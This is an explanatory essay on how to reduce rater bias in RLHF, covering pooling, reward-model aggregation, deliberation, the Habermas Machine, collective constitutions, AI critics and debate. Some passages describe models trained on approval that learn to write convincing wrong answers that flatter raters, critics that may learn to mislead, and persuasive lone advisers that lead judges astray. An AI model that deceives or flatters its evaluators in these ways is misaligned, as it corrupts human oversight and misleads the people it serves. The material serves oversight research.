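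Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance in a game about harvesting trees. In most of the studies, each participant believed that the other three group members were people, though they were computer programs. The four positions ranged from very poor fields to rich ones, and an AI assistant could add to some harvests. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant: help the worst-off, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning their own position and others afterwards.

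Each odds ratio in the table is the odds that people behind the veil choose to help the worst-off, divided by the odds that people without it do. If people without the veil would split evenly, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that 72% of those behind it choose to help the worst-off.

| Study | People recruited | What changed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
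| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The principles had only the labels A and B | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

The two large studies give the best estimate of the effect's size. The fifth study used charts of the outcomes but did not describe the principles in words, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need such descriptions to reason morally.

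Choices made behind the veil often lasted after it was removed. The researchers gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. This resembles the retention test, except that the new information gives people an incentive to change their minds, not a better reason to. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, about 30% kept their choice whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

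During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gave Americans a harder case. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants judged whether a doctor may give it to the younger patient. Some first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient and said what they would want for themselves.

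In the first experiment, with 414 people, 66% of those who had done the exercise approved of saving the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others (an odds ratio of 1.69). In the second, with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53% (an odds ratio of 1.40). Among participants aged 60 or over, 33% approved without the exercise and 62% with it. Age no longer predicted judgements among those who had done the exercise. Only 110 participants were 60 or over, so the percentages for that group are rough.

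This veil was weaker than the one in the harvesting game because participants knew their own age and had to imagine not knowing which patient they were. Some of the age difference remained during the exercise, when 83% of people aged 18 to 30 wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those aged 60 or over.

### Does the veil favour one view of fairness?

In the harvesting game, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. Yet *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports that it made people favour the greater good across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) takes these findings as support for consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right.

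The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had already disagreed about what people would choose. Rawls expected them to protect the worst position, and Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return. Suppose four people would harvest 10, 20, 40 and 50 trees without help. An assistant that helps the two poorest might change this to 20, 30, 40 and 50, and one that maximises the harvest might change it to 10, 20, 65 and 75. Someone who fears ending up last prefers the first outcome, where the worst position gets 20 trees rather than 10, while someone who wants the best average prefers the second, with 42.5 trees rather than 35. Neither knows which of the four they will be, so neither can be favouring themselves.

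The ventilator exercise tends to favour Harsanyi's answer because it specifies equal odds and asks people what they want for themselves. If n people have outcomes u₁ to uₙ, someone with an equal chance of being any of them can expect (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, so the best choice for this person is the one with the largest total. Saving the older patient gives an average of 7.5 extra years and saving the younger gives 27.5, so a self-interested person who cares about expected years would save the younger. The exercise therefore settles how to weigh one patient's years against the other's before people consider the moral question.

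Defenders of the veil can reply that impartiality means equal odds. One of the seven earlier experiments concerned a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. People who imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten later gave more support to saving the pedestrians than people who imagined a 90% chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's perspectives, so neither explains the difference. But equal odds also turn self-interest into a preference for the largest total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of impartiality from that of favoring the largest total.

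Weidinger and colleagues instead reply that if the veil only made people protect themselves against a bad position, their attitudes to risk should predict their choices. In the first study, those attitudes explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political orientation explained at most 2.5%, and unprompted mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off has an obvious reason to mention fairness. The veil also changed choices in the fourth study, where participants knew they had no human partners to be fair to.

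The game also offers only two principles, which limits what it can show. Earlier experiments found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the rest. Weidinger and colleagues recommend offering such options, and accept that evidence about people's choices can't settle which principle is right.

The veil's best result for a developer is that it reduced the influence of participants' own age on their ventilator judgements, because a judge's age is irrelevant on either view of distribution. The overall shift towards the younger patient is harder to count as a correction, since it depends on how the exercise weighs the patients' interests. A developer that uses the veil for cases like the tenant's would also have to decide how to weigh a landlord's reputation against a tenant's grievance.

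Hiding which company made each answer is simpler, because raters don't need the name to judge an answer and nobody has to decide how to weigh competing interests. Hiding more can do harm, as in the CUDA example, where the rater preferred a hidden failure because he saw only the log. The rater in the antibiotics case has no personal stake to hide, but he does need the pharmacist's note.

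## Do pooling and deliberation remove raters' biases?

Raters often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. A developer can deal with disagreement by pooling, which combines the raters' verdicts without changing their views. It can also have the raters deliberate, exchanging reasons before they decide, which may change their views.

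### What averaging removes

Suppose raters score an answer from 0 to 100, and the score from the corrected standpoint is t. Rater i's score is t + b + eᵢ. The shared bias b is the amount by which raters of this kind overrate such answers on average. The rater's deviation eᵢ averages zero over many answers and has a standard deviation of s, the individual spread. Any two raters' deviations have a correlation of ρ, because people who follow the same guidelines or remember the same headline tend to make similar errors.

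The average of n scores misses t by b plus the average deviation. The variance of that average deviation contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², all divided by n², which simplifies to s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The expected squared error of the pooled score is therefore

b² + s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. The table gives the typical error (the square root of this expression) when s = 20 and ρ = 0.2.

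| Number of raters | Shared bias of 10 | Shared bias of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| No limit | 13.4 | 10.2 |

With a shared bias of 10, going from one rater to five cuts the error by almost a third, but no number of raters brings it below 13.4. Five raters with half that bias have an error below 13.4. A developer that already has five raters per answer would therefore reduce the error more by giving them a pharmacology lesson that halved their bias than by hiring a thousand more people who hadn't taken it.

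The developer can't detect the shared bias, b, from the scores, because the developer sees only how far raters differ from one another. If a thousand people all overrate flattery by 10 points, that error creates no differences among them.

### Majority votes

For choices between two answers, the corresponding result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters decide independently and that each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter and approaches certain error. For five voters, the majority is right with probability

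10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 raters, these figures become about 98% and 2%.

Pooling can make verdicts less accurate even when raters are right more than half the time on average. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on easy medical questions and 30% of the time on questions that involve a popular misconception, with equal numbers of each. An individual rater is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 16% of the others, or 58% overall. Accuracy drops on the misconception questions, where a model could learn to flatter raters.

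### When raters differ in ways the reward model cannot see

Most developers train a reward model on everyone's verdicts instead of holding a vote on each pair, so the verdicts are combined without anyone choosing a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which rule the reward model follows when verdicts depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or medical knowledge.

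With unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

Borda count, which scores each answer by its average win rate against the others, can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters believe that antibiotics help with colds, and they rank the flattering answer first, a polite correction second and a curt correction third. The other 40 rank the polite correction first, the curt one second and the flattering answer last. The flattering answer beats each correction 60% of the time. The polite correction beats the flattering answer 40% of the time and the curt one every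 time, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

If a gushing version of the flattering answer replaces the curt correction, and everyone ranks it just below the original flattering answer, the original's average rises to 80% and the polite correction's falls to 40%. The raters' medical knowledge hasn't changed, but the reward model now favours flattery. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the drawbacks of Borda count: the result depends on which alternatives the developer happened to sample, and more data doesn't help.

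A reward model also fails to capture how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives 20 units to each of the remaining 20%. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of the verdicts are against mentioning it. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the verdicts would split the same way, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units.

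Both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method can distinguish them using the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. It matters for the corrected standpoint because an observer who vividly pictured a poor student's situation would presumably care how much she stood to gain. But giving more weight to intense preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

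Hidden differences do no harm when they act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect the harmful kind. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range indicates that raters were judging by different standards. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of verdicts scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One version of the new model, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

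This guards against contested answers, whichever side is right. A correction that ill-informed raters dislike would also get a wide range of ratings, so the same caution would count against it.

Training on one rater's verdict per pair can also make a reward model overconfident. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, but only at 0.57 for questions with several, such as which season is best. Training with votes simulated by a language model raised the second correlation to 0.63.

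Recording who gave each verdict helps more directly. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct for hidden differences between raters even if it knows only that two comparisons came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons are too limited and that developers need preferences over three answers at a time.

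### Calibrating each rater

When raters give scores, they also differ in how they use the scale. A lenient rater might give a poor answer 70 while a severe one gives a good answer 60, and the raw numbers would then put the two in the wrong order. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that rater j gives as

αⱼr + βⱼ + noise,

where r is the reward model's score for the answer. The offset βⱼ is higher for lenient raters, and the slope αⱼ is higher for raters who spread their scores widely.

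Most people rate too few answers to give reliable estimates of these two numbers, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. If τ² and V are both 100, the weight is one half, and a rater who seems 12 points more lenient than average is treated as 6 points more lenient.

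Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues had examined. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Correcting the offset alone reduced it by 7.46%. The method needs at least five ratings from each person, and demographic information can't replace them because it explained almost none of the differences between raters. The method's accuracy also depends on the underlying reward model. In a test on coherence ratings, the method more than doubled the error with two of four base models.

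The correction doesn't change which of two answers the reward model scores higher for a given rater, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope preserves their order. The model predicted 68.34% of choices correctly both before and after the correction. The size of the scores still matters in some kinds of training, and in one of Raj's tests the correction prevented a collapse that occurred with uncorrected rewards.

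In the averaging formula, calibration reduces the part of s that comes from leniency and severity but does not change b. It aims to predict the score a rater would actually give, so if everyone adds 10 points for flattery, a perfectly calibrated model will predict those 10 points for everyone. Calibration also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that people with few ratings are pulled most strongly towards the average, and that they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

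### What discussion can add, and how it can mislead

Pooling raters' verdicts can't add knowledge that none of them used in reaching those verdicts. Discussion can, because a rater who knows what antibiotics do can tell the others. Suppose five raters are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority would be right 32% of the time. If discussion always led the group to adopt the right answer when at least one member had it, the group would be right 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

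Groups come closest to removing their members' biases when a right answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. A standard example is the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards they must turn over to test a rule. In an experiment Moshman and Geil published in 1998, about one in ten students solved it alone, but three-quarters of groups did.

Discussion can also bring in considerations that nobody had given enough weight. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The system in the early 2000s used time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. In public consultations, people asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. The revision took 20 years and produced a system that used ten variables.

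People may also agree with a group without learning anything from it. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone before them had given the same obviously wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time. If four raters copy the first to speak, ρ in the averaging formula rises to 1. The typical error in the earlier example then returns to 22.4, the same as for one rater, even though the developer sees five people in perfect agreement.

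Discussion can also cause group polarisation, in which a group that already leans one way comes to lean further that way. Moscovici and Zavalloni found this in 1969 among French students, whose favourable view of de Gaulle and unfavourable view of Americans both became stronger. One explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the side that most of them already favour. For example, five raters who sympathise with the tenant may each start with a different reason for approving of fake reviews and finish the discussion with all five. The shift is an improvement if the reasons are good, but if the initial lean was a shared bias, discussion has increased that bias.

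Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of citizens discusses public policy, can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and can lead to better decisions or worse ones, according to studies cited in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Research hasn't settled which effects dominate.

### The Habermas Machine

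Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of deliberation while avoiding some of its social pressures. They built a system that they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never speak to one another. They deal privately with an AI mediator, usually in groups of five:

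1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
3. Participants rank the leading statements and write private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and participants vote again.

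The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment, they ranked statements that used their criticisms above ones that ignored them, so the effort they had put into the revision doesn't fully explain their preference.

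Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that divided 80 to 20 scored 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, and in the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

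Conformity may have contributed to this, since people moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%. But the machine's statements still reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and an analysis of the text found that their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

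In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 representative participants discussed the same nine questions in many separate groups. If people had only conformed, each group should have moved towards its own initial majority, but on five questions the groups tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, which polarisation could also explain. Polarisation is a less natural explanation for the rise in support for easier asylum entry from 39% to 51%, although some of those who did not support it at first may have been neutral rather than opposed. The analysis was exploratory, and opinions on Brexit did not move.

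None of this shows that the groups became better judges. The questions had no answer key, and the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that such events usually include. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine only looks for common ground among already informed participants and does not inform them itself. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

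This would matter a great deal for factual questions. In the text analysis, 96% of the group statements fell between the positions of the group's members. A compromise may suit a dispute about the voting age, but if four raters think antibiotics cure colds and one knows they don't, a statement that antibiotics sometimes help is still false. The machine also selects statements for predicted approval, which is how Wen and colleagues' models learned to write convincing wrong answers.

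Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The voting rule is at least a visible choice. The designers could change it to give minorities more weight, whereas a developer that trains an ordinary reward model gets Borda count without having chosen it.

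### Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can also ask the public for general principles instead of verdicts on particular answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they couldn't use, which left 275 statements.

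To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. A statement accepted by 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller scores 0.69. One accepted by 86% of each group scores 0.74, although slightly fewer people accept it overall. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

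Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. The comparison also can't show whether voting improved the participants' judgement, because the two constitutions differed in content as well as origin.

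*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group, but it does little for a minority spread across both. A principle that would harm 5% of each group still scores 0.90 if everyone else accepts it. The method also can't remove an error that both groups share. Participants could read one another's statements but had little chance to question the reasons behind them, so the process is closer to pooling than to deliberation.

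### Agreement gained and accuracy gained

Raters who discuss their verdicts will probably agree more afterwards, but the discussion may not be the cause. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators reviewed their own answers. When they rated film reviews from 1 to 10, their agreement rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Their accuracy also improved. A trial of discussion therefore needs a comparison group that gets extra time but no discussion.

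Agreement can also rise because people have seen the expected answer. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, 12 trainee annotators labelled messages and then revised their labels after viewing a reference version. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. According to the paper, the second figure measures how far the annotators responded to the reference, not their independent reliability.

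*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) used a task closer to a rater's job and measured accuracy. People tried to identify machine-written text, first alone and then in groups, some of which had a chatbot to encourage discussion. Six of the ten groups with the chatbot did better than their members had alone. In a regression, however, the chatbot had no significant effect on its own. It seemed to help people who already thought group work was effective.

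Language models can hold such discussions much more cheaply, with mixed results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), models that discussed their labels became more accurate and agreed more with each round on all five datasets. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), however, two AI annotators acting as experts disagreed about 110 utterances, and debate settled 100 of these disagreements, but the final labels matched the human experts' consensus in only 21.8% of the 110 cases. Even when the models started from the human experts' own initial labels, their discussions reached the experts' eventual consensus only about half the time.

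*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested groups of AI agents on the Wason task, where discussion helps people a lot. Each agent started with the answer a real participant had given before discussion. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not track accuracy. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did.

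To measure what discussion adds, a developer can have raters record their verdicts before talking, then compare the group's final verdict with the majority of those first verdicts, and both with an answer key. Comparing the final verdict with the average individual's would credit discussion with an improvement that pooling alone could have produced. The developer should look especially at pairs where only one rater in five was right at the start, because a majority vote gets all of them wrong.

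## Do AI-written critiques help raters judge better?

If none of the five raters in a group knows what antibiotics do, no amount of discussion will tell them. A developer could hire a pharmacist, but raters judge answers on every subject and no single expert covers them all. A cheaper option is to have a second language model, the critic, point out flaws to each rater. This takes four steps:

1. A language model answers a prompt, for instance by telling the woman with a cold to take her antibiotics in the morning.
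2. The critic receives the prompt and the answer and lists the flaws it finds. Here it might quote the advice and comment that antibiotics don't act on cold viruses.
3. The rater checks the comments, discards any that are mistaken and gives a verdict on the answer.
4. The developer adds the verdict to the reward model's training data, and the reward model then helps train the model that wrote the answer.

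The method assumes that checking a flaw is easier than finding one. The rater may never have thought to question the woman's plan, but after reading a critique of it he can look up the fact in a minute. Critiques can therefore supply two of the ideal observer's traits: knowledge, and attention to things the rater knows but has overlooked. They do little to reduce partiality. The rater who sides with the tenant already knows that fake reviews are false, so he learns nothing new from a critique that points this out.

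### Flaws found and flaws invented

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested whether AI-written critiques help raters find flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters listed every flaw they could find, and some also saw eight critiques from a model trained to write them. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. For model-written summaries, the share in which raters found at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

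Raters can find more fault without judging better, as the raters in the earlier example did when their developer told them to be critical. Saunders and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the counts alone whether a critique was a sound one of a poor answer or a misleading one of a good answer. So they had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Other raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

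The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from raters with help and 73% from raters without it. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this check had a real flaw, so the check doesn't measure how often help leads raters to mark down a good answer.

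McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, reviewing computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors for OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers used these programs to train and test a critic called CriticGPT. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Contractors also preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors.

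CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People reported the fewest imaginary or trivial flaws, models reported the most, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance of the two would be best for training.

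They also tried a simpler version of CriticGPT, which wrote a single critique instead of searching for the best of several. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The test also had no planted flaws, so some contractors may have accepted a false complaint.

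The critic can also learn to mislead. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using contractors' rankings of its critiques, so its training rewarded sounding right, as it does for any model trained on approval. The planted bugs reduce this risk, because a contractor who has just inserted a bug knows what a good critique should mention. But the researchers did not train a model on verdicts from raters who had critiques to help them. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which might make RLHF worse if they are consistent.

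### Adding a second adviser

A second model can help protect a rater from a mistaken critic by rebutting it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The models that advised them or debated for them could read the stories, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations matched the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with two debaters. In earlier research, people who could read the text scored 89% on similar questions.

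More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This suggests that a true answer is easier to defend when both sides are present, at least if the judge can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

The benefit shrinks when the judge already has the relevant information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate beat answering without help but did not beat giving the judge the text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate offered little or no advantage. Much of the gain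 in Khan and colleagues' study may therefore have come from judges seeing parts of the story, and a rater who can look up facts about antibiotics has less to gain.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a real critic makes mistakes. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong answer, though slightly worse at accepting a correct one.

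Newer studies have tested people on questions about which they already hold false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged claims about the disease as true or false, both before and after help from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

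Debate improved both groups by about 7 points, so the sceptics did not simply dismiss the side they disliked. But they were only about 2 points behind both before and after debate. Because the gap was so small to begin with, the study can't show much about whether debate reduces partiality.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had each participant judge a single debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a lone adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

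This study also included a version of the transfer test, in which some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related question. For example, a judge who learned from a debate about American aviation policy that supersonic airliners had really flown should also do better on a question about a crash involving one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for that claim.

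### When the assistant is wrong

Average accuracy can hide large changes in both directions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when judges started with the wrong answer and a lone adviser argued for the right one, 74.7% of their verdicts were right afterwards. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right, and only 39.5% among judges with mainstream views.

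Researchers call it over-reliance when people do worse with a mistaken assistant than they would have done alone. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found this in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers, who trusted a model's explanations too much when these were wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a persuasive explanation "spoon-feeds" raters the answer and they always defer to it.

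The most detailed evidence on how to avoid this comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers were accurate. Raters could search the web. An AI assistant also searched it, then selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

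Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on those 280 sentences, or whether it was higher or lower than with no help.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
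| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Verdict alone | Significantly better | Slightly worse, but not significantly |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations significantly improved accuracy overall, to 73.3%. The reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right, but lowered accuracy enough when they were wrong to cancel the gain. Quotations may be safer because the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from a good source, and a rater given only the quotations doesn't see that conclusion.

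The two opposed outputs worked like a one-round debate, and raters may have ignored them. That would fit Kenton and colleagues' results, because these raters could search the web and did not depend on the debaters for information.

The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with its confidence score now made raters less accurate. The result of a single test of an assistant may therefore not hold as raters gain experience.

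Over-reliance appears milder in two studies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly, although they still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court documents. Its users caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following incorrect ones.

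A net gain of this kind is a good reason to use an assistant in a court, where each document needs one decision. But in training, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number, because the model learns from that pattern.

### A gain in accuracy that makes errors more alike

Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs of medical answers, and an AI assistant judges 75 of the pairs correctly. Without help, each rater judges 70% correctly. The developer can show the raters the assistant's verdict with its reasons, or only its evidence. The raters decide independently after seeing any help.

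| Help | Accuracy on the 75 pairs where the assistant is right | Accuracy on the 25 pairs where it is wrong | Overall accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Verdict with reasons | 90% | 40% | 77.5% | 82% |
| Evidence only | 80% | 70% | 77.5% | 92% |

Both kinds of help raise an individual rater's accuracy by 7.5 points. But the majority vote becomes slightly less accurate when raters see verdicts, and much more accurate when they see only evidence. This is because verdicts lead raters to make the same mistakes, and pooling their votes does little to remove shared errors. The correlation between any two raters' errors rises from 0 to 0.27 with verdicts, but only to 0.01 with evidence.

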